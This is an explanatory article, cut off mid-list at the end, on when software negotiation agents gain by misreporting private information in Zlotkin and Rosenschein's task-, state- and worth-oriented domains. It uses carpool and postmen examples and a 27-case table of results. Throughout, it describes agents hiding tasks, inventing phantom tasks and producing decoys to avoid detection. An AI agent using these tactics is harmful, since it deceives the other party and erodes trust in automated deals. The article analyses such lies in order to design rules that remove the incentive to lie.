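# When AI agents gain by misreporting in a negotiation: task-, state- and worth-oriented domains

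## Private information, deals and the incentive to misreport

Automated negotiation is bargaining between computer programs, called agents, that act for different people or companies. Agents may divide up work, share a resource, arrange a meeting or settle a price. Each agent usually has information about its user that the other side cannot observe, such as which jobs the user needs done or how much the user would pay. The agreement depends on what the agents report, so an agent can sometimes do better for its user by reporting something false. During the 1990s the computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein worked out conditions under which this happens. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996), they traced the incentive to misreport to the domain, meaning the class of situations in which the agents negotiate, and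 to the kinds of agreement that the rules permit.

### A school run

One of their examples is a carpool between neighbours whose children attend some of the same schools. The parents might divide the schools between them permanently, alternate between odd and even days, or toss a coin each morning. A small version with invented numbers shows where a parent could make a false declaration.

Ana and Ben live next door. Each has one child at a school to the north and one at a school to the south. The round trip takes 10 minutes to the northern school and 20 to the southern one, so a parent who visits both drives for 30 minutes. Each parent has a software agent negotiate the school run. One parent should take both northern children and the other both southern ones, but each would prefer the shorter northern trip. If the agents report truthfully and the rules treat them alike, a coin toss decides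 who goes where. Each parent then expects to drive for 15 minutes instead of 30, a saving of 15.

Suppose instead that Ana's agent declares only her southern child and leaves out the northern one. Ana would then appear to face a 20-minute drive if she acted alone. Sending her south would appear to save her nothing, while sending her north with Ben's child would appear to save each parent 10 minutes, so the agents send her north. Her undeclared child rides along without lengthening the trip, and Ben takes her other child south. Ana is certain to save 20 minutes, and Ben saves 10.

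Ana's agent could also have invented a job. If it had claimed an errand beyond the northern school that stretched the trip to 30 minutes, Ben would have gained nothing by going that way. Ana would again have made the northern trip, and she would have skipped the errand. Ben's agent has the same options. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an omitted job a hidden task. They call an invented job a decoy if the agent could produce it on demand and a phantom if it couldn't.

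### Deals and what they are worth

Ana's agent can misreport its private information, meaning facts that are relevant to the agreement and that only one side knows. A misreport is any declaration of private information that differs from the truth, whether it leaves facts out or invents them. In a setting like the school run, a deal divides all the declared tasks between the agents. If the agents fail to agree, the conflict deal takes effect, and each agent does its own tasks.

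Zlotkin and Rosenschein measure what a deal is worth to an agent by the work it saves. Write T for the agent's own set of tasks, c(T) for its stand-alone cost, meaning what the agent would pay to do those tasks without any agreement, and D for the tasks that the deal assigns to it. Then

utility of the deal = c(T) − c(D).

A postman who would have walked five miles alone but walks three under the deal has a utility of two. The conflict deal, which takes effect if an agent refuses to agree, always has a utility of zero, so no agent will accept less. Economists call a deal individually rational if it gives every party at least zero, and Pareto optimal if no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for another.

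A misreport changes the first term of the formula as the other side calculates it, because the other side cannot observe T and has to trust the declared version. By omitting a child, Ana's agent lowered her apparent stand-alone cost from 30 minutes to 20, which made the southern trip appear to save her nothing instead of a modest amount. Her apparent utility from the northern trip was 20 − 10 = 10, but her real utility, which depends on the tasks she actually had, was 30 − 10 = 20.

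### The product of the gains

Several deals may be both individually rational and Pareto optimal, so the agents need a way to choose among them. The standard answer comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and measured each person's satisfaction on a scale where zero means no cooperation. He argued that a reasonable rule for choosing an agreement should meet four conditions. It should never select an agreement if another would be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, it should give them equal satisfaction. If it selects an agreement from one set, it should select the same agreement from any subset that contains it. Finally, because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary, changing the unit should not affect which agreement is selected.

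The only rule that satisfies all of these conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two gains, u₁ × u₂. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that the product-maximizing agreement lies at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and Nash counts lotteries among the available agreements. The set of agreements therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Within the square, symmetry and efficiency force the choice of (1, 1). The original set is smaller and still contains that point, so the choice there must be the same.

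In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. At the solution, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves him 12 units better off on his scale and Jack 5 units better off on his. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. That bargain has a larger sum (18 against 17) but a smaller product (56 against 60). The sum is a poor guide because it depends on the units. If Jack's satisfaction were measured in hundredths of a unit, the original bargain would have a much larger sum than the alternative. The product ranks the two bargains in the same order whatever the units.

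Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider the Nash solution a reasonable outcome for software agents and do not require a particular procedure for reaching it. They define a class of product-maximizing mechanisms, where a mechanism is a protocol (the rules about which offers the agents may make, and in what order) together with a recommended strategy. A mechanism is product-maximizing if the protocol treats the agents symmetrically, neither agent gains by abandoning the strategy while the other follows it, and two agents that follow it reach the deal with the largest product of gains. Ties are broken by choosing the deal with the largest total gain, and any remaining ties are broken at random.

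One member of the class is their monotonic concession protocol. At each step both agents propose a deal at the same time, and neither may demand more than it did before. They agree once one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for, and they fall back on the conflict deal if neither concedes. In one suitable strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown makes the next concession. This criterion comes from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, and the game theorist John Harsanyi showed that it leads to Nash's solution. The agents could equally well compute the same deal in one step. Working with the whole class is useful because a theorem about lying then holds for every procedure that ends at the same deal.

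Nash's result does not fit this case exactly, because his proof needs a continuous range of agreements and a fixed division of tasks offers only a few. In the truthful school run, two divisions tie with a product of 20 × 10 = 200, so a coin toss decides between them. After Ana's omission, giving her the northern trip appears to have a product of 10 × 10 = 100, and every alternative appears to have a product of zero. A misreporting agent benefits partly by exploiting such gaps between the possible deals.

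A more serious difference is that Nash assumed each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", while software agents meeting for the first time have no such knowledge. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore add an opening round in which both agents declare their tasks. The calculation then proceeds as before, using the declared figures.

### The designers' meeting

Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, imagine a standards committee where designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony decide how their electronic personal assistants will schedule meetings with one another. One designer wants quick agreements, even if they fall somewhat short of the best. The designer from IBM wants rules that manipulative agents cannot exploit. Another cares most about the average benefit across all the agents. The theorist's job is to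 tell the designers which properties each set of rules has in the domain at hand, so that they can choose among them.

After the meeting, each company builds its agent in private. The committee can fix the protocol, but it can only recommend a strategy, because each company programs its own. A recommendation is stable, in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's terms, if no company has a reason to depart from it. A company could plausibly have such a reason. Rosenschein and Zlotkin cite a newspaper column by Michael Schrage about a scheduling agent that invents an appointment for its owner to push a group meeting to a more convenient hour.

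This picture depends on assumptions that Zlotkin and Rosenschein make in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*: designers want to maximize expected gain, every agent can do every job at the same cost, and agents keep their public commitments, under compulsion if necessary. They also assume that no money changes hands and that each negotiation stands alone, so a lie in one has no effect on later ones. These last two assumptions are the most doubtful for the many commercial agents that will pay money and meet repeatedly.

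An incentive to lie undoes the committee's work even if every designer would have preferred honesty all round. The school run shows how.

| What the agents declare | What happens | Ana saves (minutes) | Ben saves (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | A coin toss decides who drives north and who drives south | 15 on average | 15 on average |
| Ana's agent hides her northern child | Ana drives north, Ben drives south | 20 | 10 |
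| Both agents hide the northern child | A coin toss decides who drives south, and both drive north | 10 on average | 10 on average |

Ana's agent gains by hiding the child if it expects Ben's agent to be honest. If it expects Ben's agent to hide a child, it gains nothing by telling the truth, since it saves Ana 10 minutes whether or not it lies. If only Ana's agent lies, the families' total driving time stays the same, but Ana saves more time and Ben saves less. If both agents lie, the total rises from 30 minutes to 40, because neither agent can arrange a lift for a child it has not mentioned.

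Lying also uses up effort. Rosenschein describes a hypothetical telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers for each call and pays the lowest bidder its own price. The computer at MCI, one of the carriers, could carry a call profitably for 18 cents a minute, but it guesses that the next bid will be 22 and asks for 21. If AT&T has bid 20, MCI loses a call that it could have carried more cheaply. Meanwhile all the carriers have a reason to hire programmers to model one another's bids, money that might otherwise go towards cheaper calls. (Paying the winner the second-lowest price removes the temptation in this case.)

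### Two strengths of honesty

Rules are called incentive compatible when honesty is in each participant's interest, but writers use the term in more than one sense. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey of the economics of designing rules for people with private information, the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972 and required that telling the truth be each participant's best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only that truth be an agent's best choice when the other agent is truthful. This makes honesty on both sides a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

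Under Hurwicz's version, an agent can tell the truth without considering the program on the other side, but under the weaker version the designer needs some reason to expect that program to be honest. If it is badly built or malicious, the guarantee fails.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that because the committee publishes the strategy as part of the standard, everyone knows what it recommends, and a company that expects the others to follow it gains nothing by departing from it. They concede that the stronger property might be desirable for strangers with no shared standard. The same rules may also have other equilibria with worse results. This troubles economists, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein are less concerned because the designers can agree on which equilibrium to play.

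According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy no rules can make truth a dominant strategy, leave every participant at least as well off as staying out, and always reach a Pareto-optimal result. Much of the later economic literature therefore asks only that truth be best on average, given what each participant believes about the others. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's positive theorems are stricter because they hold in every encounter of a given class, where an encounter is one negotiation with each agent's actual tasks or goals. Even an agent that knew the other's tasks would gain nothing by lying to a truthful partner.

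### What the revelation principle does not promise

In a direct mechanism, participants report their private information and a fixed rule turns the reports into an outcome. The revelation principle states that a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any set of rules. This can make the problem of misreporting look solved.

Economists call a participant's private information its type. Suppose that a participant of type t does best under the original rules by sending the message m(t). A new mechanism can take a reported type t′ and produce the outcome that the message m(t′) would have produced under those rules. A participant of type t that falsely reports t′ then gets what it would have got by sending m(t′). It does best by reporting t truthfully, because this produces the outcome of m(t), its best message under the original rules.

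Removing the incentive to misreport can leave the outcome of a negotiation unchanged, as a haggling example from Ohio State University shows. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average. Suppose the seller would accept 60 and the buyer names 100. If the seller names 60, the price is 80; if she names 80, it is 90. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate, but she risks losing the sale. A buyer who names 70 would have traded with her at 65 if she had named 60, but walks away if she names 80. The equivalent direct mechanism asks for her true minimum and then adds the exaggeration on her behalf, so she loses nothing by being honest. It also loses any sale that her exaggeration would have lost under the old rules.

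The revelation principle does not change an existing haggling protocol. Agents that name prices and split the difference still have a reason to shade those prices in their own favor, and only different rules, run by someone both sides trust to apply them, would change that. The principle helps theorists find the best achievable result by searching only truthful direct mechanisms instead of every conceivable procedure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that such mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions and that the principle does not rule out other, worse equilibria. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that although the agents' strategies become simple, the mechanism may become complicated.

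### Three kinds of domain

Whether a reasonably simple protocol already rewards honesty depends on the domain, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three broad types.

In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of jobs that it could do alone, without interference, and negotiation only redistributes those jobs. The school run is an example of such a domain, provided that each parent has a car.

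In a state-oriented domain, each agent wants the world to end up in one of its goal states, and actions can have side effects that help or hinder the other agent. For example, if a couple share one car and work in different places, either can spoil the other's plan by driving off.

In a worth-oriented domain, each agent assigns a value to every possible end state, so it can accept a partial result. The standard example is the Tileworld, a grid where agents push tiles into holes of different values and may settle for filling only some of the holes.

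The three types of domain are nested. Any list of tasks can be rewritten as a goal, the set of end states in which all the tasks are done, so every task-oriented domain is also state-oriented. Any goal can be rewritten as a scale of values, with a positive value for the goal states and zero for the rest, so every state-oriented domain is also worth-oriented. For a given kind of deal, a profitable lie in a task-oriented domain is therefore also an example of a profitable lie in the two wider classes. Guarantees of honesty carry over only from a wider class to a narrower one, and Rosenschein reports that lying is harder to prevent in the wider classes.

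Whether an agent gains by lying depends on the kind of deal as well as the domain. If Ana and Ben's schools stay where they are, the agents could replace the division of trips with a weighted lottery in which one parent makes every declared trip and the other makes none. With truthful reports, each parent has an even chance of driving for 30 minutes, and each still saves 15 minutes on average. If Ana's agent hides the northern child, the product rule gives her only a one-in-three chance of making all the declared trips. But when Ben is chosen, she still has to drive the hidden child north herself, which takes 10 minutes. Her expected driving time is (1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 10), or 16⅔ minutes, so the lie that helped her under a fixed division now reduces her saving from 15 minutes to 13⅓. The lottery does not always remove the incentive to lie, though. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a road map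 on which an agent gains by inventing a delivery even under an all-or-nothing deal.

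## Task-oriented domains: hiding and inventing work

Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a task-oriented domain as the set of all possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function c. For any finite set of tasks X, c(X) is the cost for a single agent to do every task in X.

The cost function must assign zero cost to doing nothing, so c(∅) = 0. It must also be monotonic, meaning that adding tasks never lowers the cost. If every task in X is also in Y, then c(X) ≤ c(Y). An encounter gives each agent a finite set of tasks, T₁ for the first agent, T₂ for the second and so on.

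Because c depends only on the list of tasks, all agents face the same costs and none can interfere with another. Tasks are indivisible, but the cost of doing several together need not equal the sum of their separate costs. The savings arise because two errands in the same street may cost barely more than one.

### Postmen, databases and faxes

In the postmen domain, each agent collects letters at a post office and has to deliver them to addresses on a road map. A task is an address for which the agent has at least one letter. Carrying letters takes no effort and a mailbox can hold any number of them, so c(X) is the length of the shortest route that starts at the post office, visits every address in X and returns. The agents can swap letters freely before they set out.

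In the database domain, the agents send queries to a common database. One agent may want the records of female employees who earn over $50,000, and the other the records of female employees with more than ten years' seniority. The cost c(X) is the smallest number of database operations needed to produce all the records, and one query can use the result of another. If selecting the female employees takes one operation and each further filter takes one more, each agent would need two operations alone, but both queries together would take only three.

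In the fax domain, an agent pays to connect to each destination and can then send any number of pages. The cost of a list is the sum of its connection charges. If both agents have faxes for London and Paris, one can send everything bound for London and the other everything bound for Paris.

Some task-oriented domains look less like errands. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two agents that move identical pegs in and out of holes. One agent cares only about the black holes and the other only about the white ones, and each agent's work is measured by how many times it picks up a peg or puts one down. The agents act on a shared world, but there are enough pegs for both, and each can reach its goal with the least work without touching the other's holes. Neither can spoil the other's goal, so the domain is still task-oriented.

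All four domains are subadditive, which means one agent can do two lists of tasks together with no more work than doing them separately. They differ in how much work a task adds to a longer list. Connecting to Paris adds the same amount whatever else is on the list, while a letter may add nothing to a postman's route or force a long detour.

### Deals with and without a lottery

A pure deal is a pair of task sets (D₁, D₂) that together cover everything in T₁ and T₂. Agent 1 does D₁ at cost c(D₁), and agent 2 does D₂ at cost c(D₂).

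A mixed deal adds a probability p. With probability p the agents carry out the division as written, and otherwise they swap shares. Their expected costs are

cost to agent 1 = p × c(D₁) + (1 − p) × c(D₂)

cost to agent 2 = (1 − p) × c(D₁) + p × c(D₂).

An all-or-nothing deal is the special case in which one share contains every task and the other is empty. Agent 1's expected cost is then p × c(T₁ ∪ T₂), and agent 2's is (1 − p) × c(T₁ ∪ T₂), where T₁ ∪ T₂ is the combined list.

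Zhang points out in *Axiomatic Characterization of Task Oriented Negotiation* that a lottery moves costs from one agent to the other without reducing them. The two expected costs above add up to c(D₁) + c(D₂) for any value of p. The agents save by regrouping tasks, and the lottery only determines how they share the saving.

One of Zhang's examples shows why agents might need an all-or-nothing deal. Agent 1 has tasks a and b, which would cost it 2 alone. Agent 2 has b and c, which would cost it 4. One agent could do all three tasks at a cost of 5, saving 1 in total. Under a pure deal, the whole saving goes to one agent. If agent 1 does only a, its cost falls to 1 but agent 2's stays at 4. If agent 2 does only c, its cost falls to 3 but agent 1's stays at 2. Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 could do all three tasks with probability p = 0.3, and agent 2 would do them otherwise. Their expected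 costs would then be 1.5 and 3.5, so each would save 0.5.

In a subadditive domain, one agent can do all the work at a total cost no higher than if two agents divided it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, were somewhat surprised to find that the agents can always reach the largest product of gains with an all-or-nothing deal. They note that dividing the letters may still take less time. If both postmen had to wait at the post office until every letter had arrived, they would rank the deals differently. The calculation also assumes that agents care only about average cost. A company that dislikes risk might prefer a certain cost of 3 to an even chance of 0 or 6.

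### The weight of the lottery

The probability in an all-or-nothing deal follows from the rule that the agents choose the largest product of gains. Write C for c(T₁ ∪ T₂), the cost of the combined list. The gains are

u₁ = c(T₁) − pC

u₂ = c(T₂) − (1 − p)C.

Adding them gives u₁ + u₂ = c(T₁) + c(T₂) − C. The probability has dropped out, so the agents are dividing a fixed total, which we can call S. The product of the gains is u₁(S − u₁), and it is largest when u₁ is half of S. Both agents therefore gain the same amount. Setting u₁ equal to u₂ gives

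c(T₁) − pC = c(T₂) − (1 − p)C

and, after rearranging,

p = (c(T₁ ∪ T₂) + c(T₁) − c(T₂)) / (2 × c(T₁ ∪ T₂)).

Monotonicity keeps p between 0 and 1, because the combined list costs at least as much as either agent's own list. Subadditivity ensures S is never negative.

If the two stand-alone costs are equal, the agents toss a fair coin to decide who does the work. Otherwise the agent with the costlier list is more likely to do it. The difference between their expected costs under the deal, pC − (1 − p)C, equals the difference between their stand-alone costs. Thus the more work an agent declares, the larger the share it takes on.

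Zhang proves that this result does not depend on using Nash's product. The egalitarian rule gives both sides equal gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In subadditive task-oriented domains with lotteries, both rules select the same deals as Nash's. With pure deals, an equal split often doesn't exist, as the three-task example shows.

Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the lottery to larger groups in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*. The agents again split the saving equally, and each agent's chance of doing everything is its stand-alone cost minus its share of the saving, divided by C, the cost of doing everything. In one example, three postmen have stand-alone costs of 6, 4 and 4, while one of them could deliver everything at a cost of 7. The saving is 14 − 7 = 7, so each gains 2⅓. The first postman has an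 11 in 21 chance of making the whole round, and each of the others has a 5 in 21 chance.

### Declaring the tasks

The agents need both lists for these calculations, so they start by declaring them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that everyone knows the map, that each agent knows only its own letters, and that both announce their lists simultaneously. Without this opening round, an agent could still lie by making the offers that an agent with a different list would make.

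A liar's risk depends on two assumptions. The first is that an agent can check whether its partner has delivered the letters handed to it. The second is that a false declaration can be discovered only during the negotiation. A liar therefore risks being caught only when the other side asks for a task that the liar has declared.

No one can ask for a hidden task, because it never appears in the deal. The liar does it privately.

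A phantom task can be discovered if the deal gives it to the other agent, who will ask for a letter that doesn't exist. If the liar keeps the phantom task, it can skip the delivery unnoticed. The liar may be able to arrange this under a pure deal, but not under an all-or-nothing deal, because the other agent will have some chance of drawing the entire list as long as that agent has any costly work of its own. A penalty for exposed lies can then make the risk unattractive.

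An agent that lies about a decoy task can avoid being caught when asked to show it, because it can create the task on the spot. How easily it can do this depends on the domain. A postman can write an extra letter in a minute, but Ana's agent almost certainly couldn't find another child for the northern school.

### A hidden letter

Zlotkin and Rosenschein show what hiding can achieve using an example with eight stops on a ring road, labelled here a to h in order. Neighbouring stops are one unit apart, and the post office is at a. Agent 1 has letters for b and f, and agent 2 has a letter for e.

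Stop e is directly opposite the post office, so agent 2, working alone, would walk 8 units. Agent 1 would also walk 8, whether it went all the way round or made separate trips to b (2 units) and f (6 units). A single trip round the ring would deliver all three letters, so the two stand-alone costs and the cost of the combined list are all 8.

Suppose first that both agents tell the truth and can make only pure deals. Whichever agent takes the letter for e has to walk 8 units and saves nothing, so the product of the two agents' gains is zero for every division. The tie-breaking rule selects the division with the largest total gain, in which one agent takes all three letters and the other stays behind. A coin toss decides who walks, so each agent expects to walk 4 units and to gain 4.

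Suppose agent 1 hides the letter for b and declares only the one for f. Its stand-alone cost appears to be 6, so it can refuse any deal that would send it to e. Agent 2 has to make that trip, and it can deliver the letter for f on the way round. Agent 1 appears to have nothing left to do, but it still delivers the hidden letter by walking to b and back at a cost of 2. Its gain rises from 4 to 6.

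Agent 2 walks 8 units, as it would have done alone, so its gain falls from 4 to zero. It agrees because the model requires agents to accept a deal that leaves them no worse off if it helps the other side. Without that rule, agent 2 could reject the deal without losing anything, which makes the example somewhat fragile. However, the hidden child in the school run shows that a lie can benefit the liar even when the other side would lose something by rejecting the deal.

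Under an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie fails. Agent 1's declared cost is 6, agent 2's is 8 and the combined list still costs 8, so

p = (8 + 6 − 8) / (2 × 8) = 3/8.

If agent 1 draws the trip round the ring, it passes b and delivers the hidden letter at no extra cost. If agent 2 draws the trip, agent 1 still has to walk to b and back. Its expected cost is

3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25,

compared with 4 if it had told the truth.

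Hiding the letter lowers agent 1's chance of making the long trip by one eighth, which reduces its expected travel by 1 unit. But it also creates a five-in-eight chance that agent 1 makes a separate 2-unit trip, which adds 1.25 units. The lie therefore leaves agent 1 worse off by 0.25 units on average, and it also lowers agent 2's expected gain from 4 to 3.

### A phantom letter

In one example of inventing work, two roads lead out of the post office. A near address lies 1 unit along one road, and a far address lies 2 units along the other. Both agents have letters for both addresses, so each would walk 6 units to deliver them alone and return.

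If both agents tell the truth under pure deals, one goes to the near address and the other to the far one. The first walks 2 units and gains 4, and the second walks 4 units and gains 2. They toss a coin for the better trip, so each expects to gain 3.

Suppose agent 1 invents another letter, for an address 3 units beyond the near one. Delivering its declared list alone would take 12 units of travel. Agent 2 won't accept the phantom letter, because that trip would take 8 units and delivering agent 2's own list takes only 6. Agent 1 therefore has to "deliver" the phantom letter itself, along with agent 2's letter for the near address, which is on the way. Agent 2 goes to the far address. Agent 1 appears to gain 12 − 8 = 4. In fact it turns back at the near address after 1 unit, so it gains 6 − 2 = 4. The lie raises agent 1's gain from 3 to 4 and cuts agent 2's from 3 to 2.

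Agent 1 also won't be caught. Agent 2 never has a reason to ask for the phantom letter, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agent 2 can't check whether agent 1 delivered its own mail.

With an all-or-nothing deal, the weight on agent 1 becomes

p = (12 + 12 − 6) / (2 × 12) = 3/4.

If agent 1 draws the work, it skips the phantom task and walks 6 units. Claiming the extra task raised the chance of this from 1/2 to 3/4, so agent 1's expected walk is 3/4 × 6 = 4.5 units and its gain is 1.5. It would have gained 3 by telling the truth.

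This calculation assumes that the lie goes undetected, but agent 2 has a one-in-four chance of drawing the whole list, and it would then ask for the missing letter. Agent 1 could avoid exposure by writing the letter, which would make the task a decoy, but it would still gain only 1.5. Agent 2 would gain 3 on average, as it would under a truthful deal. Walking to the invented address would use up the lost 1.5 units.

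| Declaration by agent 1 | Agent 1's gain, pure deal | Agent 1's gain, all-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road: the truth | 4 | 4 |
| Ring road: hides the letter for b | 6 | 3.75 |
| Two roads: the truth | 3 | 3 |
| Two roads: invents a distant letter | 4 | 1.5, if undetected |

### What the lottery changes

Under pure deals, two divisions tie in each example when both agents tell the truth, and agent 1 gains by lying to rule out the one it likes less. On the ring road, it makes the long trip look like too much travel for itself. On the two roads, it makes one direction look like too much travel for agent 2.

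With so few possible deals, even a slight misreport can have a large effect. Suppose agent 1 could make its stand-alone cost on the ring road look like 7.9 instead of 8. The trip round the ring would then appear to leave it worse off, so agent 2 would be certain to go, instead of having an even chance of going. Under an all-or-nothing deal, the same misreport would lower agent 1's chance of making the trip only from 0.5 to about 0.494. The probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no sudden jump for agent 1 to exploit.

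An agent can also gain by lying in a larger group, although it may gain less. In an example from Yagodnick and Rosenschein, each of three postmen has letters for the same three addresses. Under a truthful pure deal, two of the trips give a gain of 6 and the third gives a gain of 4, so each postman's expected gain is 5⅓. One postman invents a letter for an address beyond one of the better ones and so guarantees itself a gain of 6. The lie adds only ⅔ to its expected gain, because it already had a two-in-three chance of getting a better trip.

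Even with the steps removed, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose it hides a job that would cost it h, and the combined list costs the same as before because the other agent has to pass that way anyway. If the liar's declared cost falls by the full h, the lottery formula reduces its expected share of the combined work by h/2. But it has to do the hidden job itself whenever the other agent draws the list. The liar loses if the other agent draws it more than half the time, as happens on the ring road. A liar with much more work than its partner will usually draw the list itself, so it will seldom have to make the extra trip and will gain overall.

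Suppose a post office has three separate roads, and the round trips to the three addresses have lengths 8, 2 and 2. Agent 1 has letters for all three addresses, and agent 2 has letters for the two near ones. Alone, they would travel 12 and 4, and one agent delivering the combined list would travel 12. If both tell the truth, agent 1 draws the list with probability 5/6, so it expects to travel 10 and gains 2. If it hides one of its letters for a near address, its declared distance falls to 10 and its probability of drawing the list falls to 3/4. It must still deliver the hidden letter when agent 2 draws the list, so its expected distance is 3/4 × 12 + 1/4 × 2 = 9.5. Its gain rises to 2.5, and agent 2's gain falls from 2 to 1.

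This is a counterexample to a theorem in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1996 paper, which states that hiding a task never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain with two agents. The last step of the proof is valid only if the liar's stand-alone cost is no higher than its partner's. The theorem holds on the ring road and in the school run, where the two costs are equal, but it can fail when the liar's cost is higher. Stricter conditions on how costs combine do not fix the theorem, because a map of separate roads from a central post office already meets the strictest condition Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider.

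## How the cost function decides whether truth pays

Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that the way costs combine when task lists are merged largely determines which lies can benefit an agent. They sort task-oriented domains into three nested classes on this basis.

### Three conditions on costs

A domain is subadditive if, for any two sets of tasks X and Y,

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).

As in the earlier examples, merging two lists never costs more than keeping them separate.

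A domain is concave if, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any further set Z,

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).

The left side is what Z adds to the longer list, and the right side is what it adds to the shorter one. Extra work in a concave domain never costs more on top of a long list than on top of part of that list. (Mathematicians usually call this property submodularity.)

A domain is modular if

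c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y),

where X ∩ Y is the set of tasks that appear on both lists. Merging two lists then saves the cost of the duplicates and nothing else. If we apply the equation one task at a time, we find that every task in a modular domain has a fixed price and that a list costs the sum of its prices.

Every modular domain is concave. By the modular equation, Z adds c(Z) − c(X ∩ Z) to the cost of X and c(Z) − c(Y ∩ Z) to the cost of Y. Since Y contains X, Y ∩ Z contains X ∩ Z, so c(Y ∩ Z) is at least as large as c(X ∩ Z) and Z adds no more to Y than to X. Every concave domain is also subadditive. When X is the empty set, the right side of the concavity condition becomes c(Z), and the condition reduces to c(Y ∪ Z) ≤ c(Y) + c(Z).

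### Where the examples belong

The fax domain is modular, because each connection has its own charge. The postmen domain is subadditive on any map, since a postman with two lists can always walk one round after the other, but on many maps it isn't concave.

In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, three roads run from the post office to the same junction. The short road is 2 units long and passes one address, the middle road is 3 units long and passes two, and the long road is 4 units long and passes three. A postman with letters for the junction and for every address on the long road goes out by the long road and comes back by the short one, walking 6 units. A letter for the address on the short road would add no distance. If the postman also has letters for the middle road, the best round goes out by the long road and back by the middle one, which takes 7 units. The letter for the short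 road would then add a detour of 2 units.

This can't happen on a map without loops. Only one path leads to each address, so a longer list never takes the postman farther from a new stop, and the domain is concave. If every address has its own road from a central post office, the domain is modular.

The domain with pegs and holes is also not concave. Suppose hole 1 is empty and holes 2 and 3 are full. An agent that has to fill hole 1 can use the peg from hole 3, so a request to empty hole 3 adds no work. If the agent also has to empty hole 2, it will move the peg from hole 2 to hole 1, and emptying hole 3 then takes two more operations.

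One-way deliveries belong to none of the three classes. Suppose two warehouses stand on opposite sides of a depot, each 1 unit away, and the drivers don't have to return. A driver travels 1 unit to make either delivery alone, but 3 units to make both. The postmen's domain is subadditive because the postmen have to come back.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify the database domain as concave. This is right if only one sequence of operations leads to each result, just as only one route leads to each address on a map without loops, but it can fail if the agent can choose between sequences. Suppose an agent wants the records of female employees who earn over $50,000, and each filter takes one operation. If it filters by sex first, it also gets the list of all female employees without an extra operation. If the agent also wants the list of everyone who earns over $50,000, it can produce both results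 in two operations by filtering by salary first, but the list of all female employees then takes a third. The same query therefore adds no operations to the smaller set of queries and one to the larger set, which concavity forbids.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also misclassify the postmen domain as modular when roads of equal length join every pair of places. With roads of length 1, a postman walks 2 units to serve one address and 3 units to serve two. The modular equation requires 2 + 2 = 4 for two different addresses. They apply the formula "number of addresses plus one" to every set, including the empty overlap between the two lists, and so subtract 1 for an empty set, whose cost is zero by their own definition. The domain is concave, because the first address costs 2 and each further one adds 1.

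In a modular domain, the total saving, c(T₁) + c(T₂) − c(T₁ ∪ T₂), equals the cost of the tasks the agents share, so agents with no common tasks gain nothing by negotiating. On the fully connected map, two postmen with one letter each for different addresses can still save one unit by having one of them deliver both letters.

| Domain | Strictest condition that it meets |
|---|---|
| Faxes; letters on separate roads from a central post office | Modular |
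| Letters on any map without loops; letters on a fully connected map with equal roads; database queries with only one route to each result | Concave |
| Letters on any map; pegs and holes; database queries with a choice of routes | Subadditive |
| One-way deliveries | None |

### The twenty-seven cases

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a verdict on each of the twenty-seven combinations of three cost classes, three kinds of deal and three kinds of lie. L means that an agent gains by the lie in at least one encounter, though the lie may fail in most others. T means that telling the truth is always best against a truthful partner. T/P means that telling the truth is best if the penalty for an exposed lie is high enough. The three entries with a dagger need a further condition on the liar's costs.

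| Costs | Deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | L | L | L |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | T† | T/P | L |
| Subadditive | Mixed | L | T/P | L |
| Concave | Pure | L | L | L |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | T† | T | T |
| Concave | Mixed | L | T | T |
| Modular | Pure | L | T | T |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | T† | T | T |
| Modular | Mixed | L | T | T |

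Eight results are enough to fill the table, because many entries imply others. A profitable lie in a modular domain also counts as one in the two wider classes, while a guarantee of honesty in a wide class also covers the narrower ones. If decoys are never profitable, phantoms can't be either, since a phantom is a decoy that the liar cannot produce.

Four of the eight results are examples of profitable lies:

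- Hiding can pay under pure deals in a modular domain. The school run is such a case, with two schools in separate directions. This fills three entries.
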